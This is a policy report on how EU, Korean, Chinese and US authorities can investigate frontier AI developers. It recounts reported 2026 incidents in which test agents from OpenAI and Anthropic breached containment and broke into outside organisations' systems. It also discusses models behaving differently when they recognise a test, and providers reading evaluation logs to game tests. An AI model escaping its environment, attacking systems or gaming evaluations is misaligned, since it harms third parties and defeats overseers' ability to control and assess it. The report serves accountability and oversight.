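The powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as an escalating sequence of requests for information, evaluations and orders. In practice, the Commission can skip or repeat some steps.

A request for information usually comes first. Under *Article 91*, European Commission officials can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires it to keep, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether it is complying. That could plausibly include the security alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June, or the internal messages about the Hugging Face break-in. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company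 stays responsible for errors and omissions.

A company that ignores the first letter does not necessarily face a fine straight away. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company then risks a fine for failing to respond. Mätzler noted in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase comes from EU competition law, under which a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined if it gives a misleading answer.

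The AI Office can choose to hold a formal conversation with the provider, called a structured dialogue, before requesting documents, requesting access to a model or ordering changes. Ahead of a test, the dialogue can cover the company's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing risk. Engineers can use it to explain a confusing document, which may make a test unnecessary. The company also learns in advance what officials are interested in.

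Outside experts can also start this process. The European Commission has an advisory panel of independent scientists, and its *AI Scientific Panel* page lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among the panel's core tasks. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its reasons. The alert allows but does not require the Commission to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company when the panel needs it for its own work.

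The next power is the model evaluation. European Commission's *Article 92* allows one on two grounds, and in both cases the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states:

- It can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient.
- It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the panel.

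Only the first ground requires officials to ask for documents before testing. If the panel raised a convincing alarm about a released model, the AI Office could go directly to testing.

Finally, Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to act. The Commission can enforce basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, without having tested anything, but it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". On that wording, the Commission could not order new safeguards just because a company's own report was alarming. It would have to evaluate the model or persuade the company to offer the safeguards itself. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle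 a case by promising to change their behaviour.

The harshest orders under Article 93 are to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Regnier told reporters on 11 September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Lawyers have disagreed about whether this power exists. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), said that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that its powers ended with fines. That seems to be legally wrong, given Article 93. His practical worry is stronger, that a restriction may achieve little if people in Europe can still reach the model over the internet.

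A recall is also of limited use against a company that replaces its models every few months. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit thought regulators should instead make clear what precautions they could demand, perhaps including a ban on internet access until the company fixes the problem.

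### What officials can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API alone gives officials roughly what a paying customer gets. The article left the details open, and the European Commission supplied them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and it entered into force on 10 August. The Commission had opened a draft for comment in the spring. Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and proposed seven improvements in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

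Under the regulation, officials can ask for access to the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, which might let them see whether a model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", but it has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

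A company could comply formally and still make testing useless, for example by offering a connection so slow that a thorough evaluation would take years. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. The company must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This should cover safety filters like the ones that hindered Hugging Face in July. To test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, officials will often need those filters turned off.

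The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could record what officials do with the model. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs might train the model to pass them, or work out which weakness the officials suspected and prepare an explanation. The Commission may use this power only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

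The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can select experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel, and it can keep a standing list to avoid a new search each time. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with any provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Providers may object with reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

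This could be awkward, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models have often gained it by working with the developers. The regulation tells the Commission to take a recent contract into account but does not make it an automatic bar, which leaves room for judgement and dispute.

Testing can take months, and a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime. In urgent cases, the regulation allows interim measures, including an order keeping a model off the market. The Commission can impose them before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs some initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

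The Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for documents, a request for model access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time the case spends in court.

### Whether this amounts to inspection

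Under the AI Act, officials with employee-level access to a model and its hosting infrastructure could examine the system for themselves. But neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation lets them enter a developer's office and go through its records.

In other fields, the Commission can inspect companies on site. Under Regulation 1/2003, the main EU regulation on enforcing competition law, its officials can enter a company's premises, examine its books, take copies, seal rooms and question staff about what they find. Lawyers call these visits dawn raids because they often come without warning. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under that act, inspectors can also demand an explanation of the company's algorithms and data handling. The AI Act does not include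 dawn raids in its rules for models, although the law firm Orrick (2024) drew lessons from the Commission's antitrust practice when it described the act's investigative powers to companies.

| What the Commission can do | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes | No express power |
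| Copy records and seal rooms on site | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Question staff during a visit | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Examine the technology | No dedicated power | Access to algorithms and explanations of them | Testing, with up to employee-level access |

The missing power to conduct dawn raids matters most when the question is what people at the company knew. For example, it is disputed when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and running the model would not reveal the date. The Commission could request the relevant messages under Article 91, but OpenAI's own staff and lawyers would search for them and decide which ones matched the request. In a dawn raid, officials copy the mailboxes and search them themselves. A dishonest company might also delete messages before answering a request, which a surprise visit makes much harder.

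Companies also get notice before testing under the AI Act, because the request for access has to state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Notice is unlikely to matter much for a model that millions of people already use, since the company can hardly swap it unnoticed. It matters more for evidence about how a company runs its tests, because the company can tidy up a testing environment before anyone arrives.

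The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not fill the gap. Its best-known effect on the AI Act was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the Omnibus changes, and there are none in Article 91 or Article 92. Christoph had found in May that the proposal did not change any of the three articles.

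The AI Office might be able to investigate a model indirectly, by visiting its developer to check a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The AI Act calls such a product an AI system and distinguishes it from the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office supervises systems from the same provider as the underlying model. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. Under a general EU regulation from 2019, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. It is unclear whether officials could then use what they found in a case about the model, and a developer would almost certainly challenge them in court.

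### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks. Press reports date the first requests between late August and 1 September because they refer to different events. Mätzler dates the request letters to 24 August. Virkkunen confirmed them to Euractiv that week, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported the Commission's public announcement on 1 September.

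There were two sets of letters, which some reports ran together. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said it did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. The letters covered three subjects:

- security, including how a developer protects its computers and buildings so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model
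- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the developer does with their recommendations
- how the developer monitors use of a model after release

The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and the training data summaries that the Act requires providers to publish. The widely quoted figure of 30 companies therefore overstates how many had to answer questions about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute cited MLex reporting that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

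These questions are well chosen for checking a safety framework. A developer that says it welcomes outside evaluators must now tell the Commission what access it gives them. But the company writes the answers itself, and Uuk, quoted by Soares, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

The requests about the summer's escapes came later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had got into three outside organisations' systems during tests, told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted by Foo (2026) on 31 July. At that stage the Commission could ask for more information but not require it. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report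 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

This is probably the best evidence so far for Benifei's position. Two companies that had come forward voluntarily, under intense public attention, still did not give the regulator what it thought it needed. They may not have been hiding anything, since they could have written the documents honestly but to answer different questions from the regulator's.

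The Commission's own account helps to date these requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. If these are the requests that Euronews described, they went out between 9 and 14 October. The Commission asked each company about:

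- every instance in which its models had breached containment
- whether any of these had affected the EU
- what it had changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices as a result

The question about every instance covers far more than the incidents that had made the news. It includes the details that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI refused to give, and OpenAI could be fined for leaving any of them out of a reply to Brussels. The question about the EU also applied to a reported case, since MLex had written in early September that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

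On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as that month but said the decision could slip to January. Opening proceedings would start the process that can lead to a fine, and the companies would have at least 21 days to respond to any preliminary findings. One likely defence is the Act's exemption for research, because both companies were testing models when the incidents happened.

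Press reports began calling the matter an investigation in October, but the Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or an interim measure. Of the six steps of verification power, it has used the third and is legally entitled to use the fourth. It seems to be preparing to do so. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. For now, the Commission's information about the escapes comes mostly from the companies whose models escaped.

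### Security, secrets and companies abroad

The most serious objection to this kind of access is that it could make models easier to steal. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another target. It would be self-defeating for the Commission to ask developers in August how they prevent theft and then make theft easier.

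The regulation deals with part of this. The Commission has to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and the expert must keep suitable arrangements in place throughout the job. Officials can also often avoid copying the weights by examining them on the developer's own machines. But the regulation does not expressly rule out taking a copy, so a lot depends on how each decision defines the access. Officials can answer many questions without the weights. For example, to find out whether a released model will help with a cyberattack, they need an unfiltered connection and enough computing power to ask it many times.

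The power to switch off logging is harder to defend on security grounds. Companies use logs to notice intruders, so disabling them would help a thief who had stolen an evaluator's password. During the summer's events, for example, OpenAI's security staff depended on alerts and server logs to notice what its agents were doing. As a compromise, the Commission or a third party it trusts could keep the logs until the evaluation is over. The condition that logging may be switched off only "to the extent necessary" would allow this.

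EU law requires officials and appointed experts to keep trade secrets confidential, including source code and training methods, which are among the most valuable things AI developers own. If a case leads to preliminary findings, the accused company can see the evidence against it, which may include a rival's documents. The regulation therefore restricts unredacted documents to a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. Competition cases have used comparable arrangements for years, often with equally sensitive commercial material.

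Most frontier developers are American, and the Commission can't send officials to search an office in San Francisco. Even a full power of entry would mainly have reached European branch offices, where there may be little to find. Remote testing is a better way to check foreign companies, because officials can do it from anywhere as long as the company connects them to the right model. The Act also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who can receive requests and has to answer them. Ultimately, foreign companies comply because they want to keep selling in Europe. A developer that pulled out of the market would have much less reason to cooperate, and the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from it.

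Political pressure could matter more than any of these legal limits. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported in July. A demand for OpenAI's weights would be far more provocative than a letter with questions. The Commission might therefore hesitate to use its strongest powers against the companies where those powers matter most.

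### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows on-site inspections, which the EU left out. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT can demand materials from an AI company and send officials into its offices to examine books, documents and other items. The minister needs a reason, such as a suspected violation or a complaint, and can order the company to stop or correct any violation the investigation confirms.

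Officials can investigate whether companies meet their duties under the law, including those in Article 32. Companies whose systems took more than a set amount of computing power to train must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry. A Korean official who doubted a submission could, at least in principle, go and look at the records behind it, though for a developer based abroad the visit would in practice be to a Korean office. The law has no detailed rules like the EU's on access to weights and employee-level testing, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

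China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 19 lets the responsible authorities carry out "supervisory inspections". Companies must cooperate, provide technical and data support, and explain how their algorithms work, how they labelled their training data, and the source, size and type of that data. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Services that could shape public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms, so the state collects information before anyone suspects a false report.

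For training data, this power is more direct than the EU's, because an official can ask for an explanation during a routine inspection. The Measures do not set out what inspectors may do on a company's premises, although Chinese authorities have further powers under cybersecurity and data laws. The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so inspectors could not use these powers to examine a model that a developer keeps for internal use, such as a Chinese equivalent of the OpenAI research prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

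## Investigating after an incident: subpoenas under general law

US officials have long had broad powers to make companies hand over records and to question their executives under oath. In autumn 2026 California and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, used those powers against OpenAI, and the FTC also used them against Anthropic. Unlike the European Commission, no US federal agency can test a developer's models on demand.

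### The case for existing law

On this view a standing AI inspectorate is unnecessary, because the laws on consumer protection, securities and charities already apply to AI developers and let officials investigate them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, came close to saying this on the day the state sued OpenAI. According to Barmann, Bonta said that "whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" and that companies should not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. Cars and toys each have a specialised federal safety regulator, so the comparison could also support creating one for AI. Still, it explains why a prosecutor need not wait for legislators to define an AI incident.

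The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has given a different reason to be wary of a new regime. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would work as a "moat" against smaller competitors. General law is hard to use this way because it doesn't require a start-up to apply for a licence or file quarterly summaries, and investigators contact the company only when something seems to have gone wrong.

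Broad laws also exclude fewer incidents by definition. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told California legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Bonta could still investigate it under general law. An investigator can also ask for staff messages about an alert, which no developer would put in a routine report.

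### How officials compel evidence

An agency can issue an investigative subpoena without a lawsuit, a judge's advance approval or proof that anyone broke the law. In California, section 11180 of the Government Code and the sections that follow it let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's authority and order people to testify or produce papers. If a dispute reaches court, judges apply the US Supreme Court's test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court said an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

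The FTC can issue civil investigative demands under section 20 of the FTC Act. In a consumer protection case, it needs reason to believe that the recipient has information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient doesn't have to be the company under suspicion, so the FTC could send a demand to Hugging Face or an outside evaluator and compare the answers with OpenAI's. (The European Commission can send requests under Article 91 only to the model's provider.) The FTC's commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising the investigation, and the demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate.

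Companies answer a civil investigative demand under oath, so a false self-report that would be mere publicity in a blog post can be a crime when an executive swears to it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Lawyers for the two sides settle most disputes by negotiating over dates, search terms and whose mailboxes to search. At the FTC, a company must discuss its objections with staff before it can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. It normally has 20 days to file the petition, or until the demand is due if that is sooner. Companies can withhold confidential legal advice, which is a large exception in practice because lawyers often run the internal investigation after an incident. They generally cannot withhold trade secrets, though the FTC must keep them confidential.

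If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, neither the FTC nor California's attorney general can fine it directly. The FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and the attorney general has to ask a state court. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Agencies usually win these cases, but a company that resists can delay compliance by months.

Courts sometimes block a demand. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked one the FTC sent to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed.

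The agency can also demand information without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business and practices, and it uses these orders to study whole industries. In January 2024 it sent orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions.

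This is probably the closest thing US law now has to a standing power to check developers' safety claims. The FTC could, for example, order every frontier developer to list the occasions on which an agent left its test environment. Because every company would get the same questions, a company that reported two escapes while its rivals reported dozens would stand out. But the answers would still be self-reports, and the FTC's studies have tended to take a year or more. Its study of AI investments took twelve months to produce a staff report.

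| Tool | What officials need | How a company can resist | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California investigative subpoena | A subject within the department's authority | Negotiate, or object and argue the point in court | State court order, then contempt |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Reason to believe the recipient has relevant information | Negotiate, then petition the commissioners | Federal court order, then contempt |
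| FTC study order under section 6(b) | No suspicion of a violation | Negotiate, then petition the commissioners | Court order; daily penalties after a formal notice |
| Congressional committee subpoena | A legitimate legislative purpose | Negotiate, or refuse and raise objections in court | Contempt of Congress or a civil lawsuit |

### What OpenAI promised California in 2025

Bonta's office had authority over OpenAI long before any agent escaped, because OpenAI began as a charity and attorneys general supervise charities. When the company wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, it needed California and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. California law also lets the attorney general summon a charity's officers, with their records, to check whether the charity is pursuing its purposes, even if no consumer has been harmed.

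In September 2025 the two attorneys general used the review to press OpenAI about young people who had died after using its chatbot. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to make sure AI was deployed safely, and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

The restructuring went ahead in October. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations". OpenAI agreed to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, to prioritise safety and to stay in California. The most concrete safety terms concerned the nonprofit board's safety and security committee, which kept the authority to halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter,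 gained the right to observe the for-profit company's board meetings and to see what that board received about safety decisions. On safety questions, the for-profit company's directors were to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

General law can therefore work before anything goes wrong, provided a company needs something from the state, but few developers will need a favour this large. The undertakings are also a poor fit for the events of July 2026. The power to stop a release would not have stopped a test of a model that OpenAI says it never meant to release, and a board committee can act only on what staff tell it.

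### The subpoena and the lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the subpoena followed on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta as saying that developers had "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, including during testing.

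The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena (quoted in Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). It describes OpenAI's response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with only high-level descriptions of some incidents. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) summarized the charge as obstruction. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

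Though thin, this response gave investigators a figure that no reporting law had produced. OpenAI admitted to at least 80 losses of control, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which drew on the complaint. Some of the people affected may have known about the undisclosed incidents, because OpenAI said on 30 September that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations.

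A count is weak evidence, however. The complaint's figures for the attack, about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 joining the break-in, were already public by early September. If the state had obtained internal messages that settled when OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, it would probably have used them in the complaint's opening pages. Instead, the state alleges there that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, which leaves open whether anyone at the company understood them.

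Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. A lawsuit is also a way to get documents. In the stage called discovery, each side can demand records from the other and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that withholds evidence.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state has to show that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. SB 53's defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith does not apply. The older law is therefore stricter than SB 53 for a company that sincerely repeats a false claim.

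The other part is public nuisance, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares. This helps with the difficulty that the agents harmed organisations that were not OpenAI's customers. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

SB 53 might have applied to part of the case. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of lacking the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. That document is OpenAI's frontier AI framework, which SB 53 obliges the company to follow. Bonta has not explained why the lawsuit seeks the older law's penalties. Vague wording in the framework may be one reason. Fortune reported that when the Midas Project alleged a different breach of SB 53 in February, OpenAI answered that the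 relevant wording in the framework was ambiguous.

The older law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the maximum would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking court orders over testing that could easily matter more than the money.

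### Other states

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, before California did, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* treats Bonta's subpoena as one of a series.

Florida's investigation began with a different kind of harm. In April, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a subpoena after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Florida sued in June. In the complaint, his office claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". Lawyers use that phrase routinely, but here it fairly describes the position of a state that has not yet seen inside the company. Uthmeier's September request for a temporary injunction cited an Axios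 report that developers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents.

On 14 October another eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws over the safety of its chatbot for users, including children. Having many investigators is useful because a company has to give them all consistent answers. But a dozen offices may each send their own questions, and smaller offices may struggle to follow up on a technical answer.

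### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A person familiar with the matter told Curi (2026) that each ran to more than 50 pages (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

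After a hacking incident, the FTC needs a company's marketing materials because, to prove deception, it has to compare what the company told consumers with what it did. The statement must also be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect a purchase or other choice. To prove unfairness, the agency must show actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A false claim that every model runs in a sealed test environment might meet the standard for deception, but a false compute figure in a confidential filing to a regulator almost certainly would not.

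On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony can fill gaps that documents leave, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. For example, an email may show that an alert reached a manager, but only the manager can say whether anyone read it.

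The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. It usually reaches a settlement order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Many orders in data security cases also require regular outside assessments, so an investigation can lead to continuing checks. These assessments have a mixed record. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, and in 2017 its outside assessor reported that its privacy controls were working, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

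General law leaves the choice of target almost entirely to the official in charge, whereas a standing regulator would normally put the same routine questions to every developer. This discretion raises a political objection to the FTC in particular, because Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in October to deal with advanced AI. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and by late October it was the only company the FTC had named as having to send executives. The FTC may have had good reasons, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

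### What Congress could add

Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI over the summer, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. A letter from a member has no legal force, so a company can respond with a press release or ignore it.

A congressional committee needs a legislative purpose to issue a subpoena, which would be easy to show while a comprehensive AI bill is before Congress. It does not need to suspect a violation or identify an injured consumer, so it could ask about things outside the FTC's theory, such as how much compute went into an internal model. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committee chairs will often be able to issue subpoenas on their own authority.

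Committees can also publish what they obtain, and they do not consider themselves bound by lawyer-client confidentiality. In 1998 the House Commerce Committee put about 39,000 internal tobacco industry documents online that the companies had claimed were legally privileged. The FTC, by contrast, keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. Publication would let outside researchers look for errors that a committee's small staff would miss, but it could also expose a security hole.

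The main weakness of congressional subpoenas is that they are hard to enforce. Defying one can be prosecuted as contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and an administration may not want to help a committee that the other party controls. Committees can instead ask a court to order compliance, but these cases have sometimes lasted longer than the Congress that began them.

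### What a company tells its investors

Anthropic was pitching a share sale to investors on the day the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. To sell shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business and risks. In its S-1, Anthropic says the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

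Liability for such statements is much heavier than under any AI law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed. They don't have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Suppose a developer raised $10 billion, and its shares fell by 10% when investors learned of a containment failure that the registration statement had left out. The developer could owe up to $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. It could reduce the sum by showing that the shares fell for other reasons.

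Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care. This gives several groups of outsiders a reason to check the company's account before the sale. No AI law in California or New York creates a similar incentive. However, these outsiders know more about revenue than about technical safeguards such as sandboxes.

Later statements come under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, which also covers companies that sell shares privately. Under this rule, the investor or the government has to show intent or, in most courts, recklessness. US appeal courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a data breach or a misuse of data as something that *could* happen when it already had. A developer that warned in general terms about agents escaping, while it knew of dozens of escapes, would risk similar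 lawsuits.

These rules protect investors, so they require disclosure of a fact only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A model's worrying score on a biological weapons test may matter a great deal to a government but have little effect on the developer's earnings next year.

### Federal channels without an investigation

AI developers were briefly under a federal reporting duty written for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and given companies 30 days to answer its questions. The Act then also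 allowed officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule covered only reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The remaining checks are largely voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that began as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. Through this testing, the center found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. But the center has no subpoena power, and developers decide which models it can test.

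In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have let a company meet a legal duty through a voluntary agreement.

On 29 September 2026 the largest developers made further commitments by signing a nonbinding framework at the White House that calls for independent audits and more internal oversight. Walker noted that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said developers would have to make the commitments more specific. The next week the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, though Curi calls this instruction a mandate. A company that ignored it would risk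 angering the president. That risk may be a stronger incentive to comply than most fines, but a court cannot apply it evenly.

Audits under the framework may prove useful. If a company published a false account of one, the FTC could treat it as deception, so investigators can test even a voluntary promise.

### The limits of starting afterwards

California served its subpoena 71 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, and the FTC sent its demands after 85 days. That is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. The lack of an inspectorate can't fairly be blamed for all of the delay, because both agencies and the European Commission had to work out what to ask. The Commission has powers designed for the purpose, yet it seems to have sent its formal questions about the escapes only in the second week of October.

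Consumer protection officials don't always wait for a scandal before investigating. Walker reported that the FTC's investigation was already under way before OpenAI's announcement in July. But investigations can take a long time. The FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in July 2023 about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of its data, and two years later the agency had announced no case.

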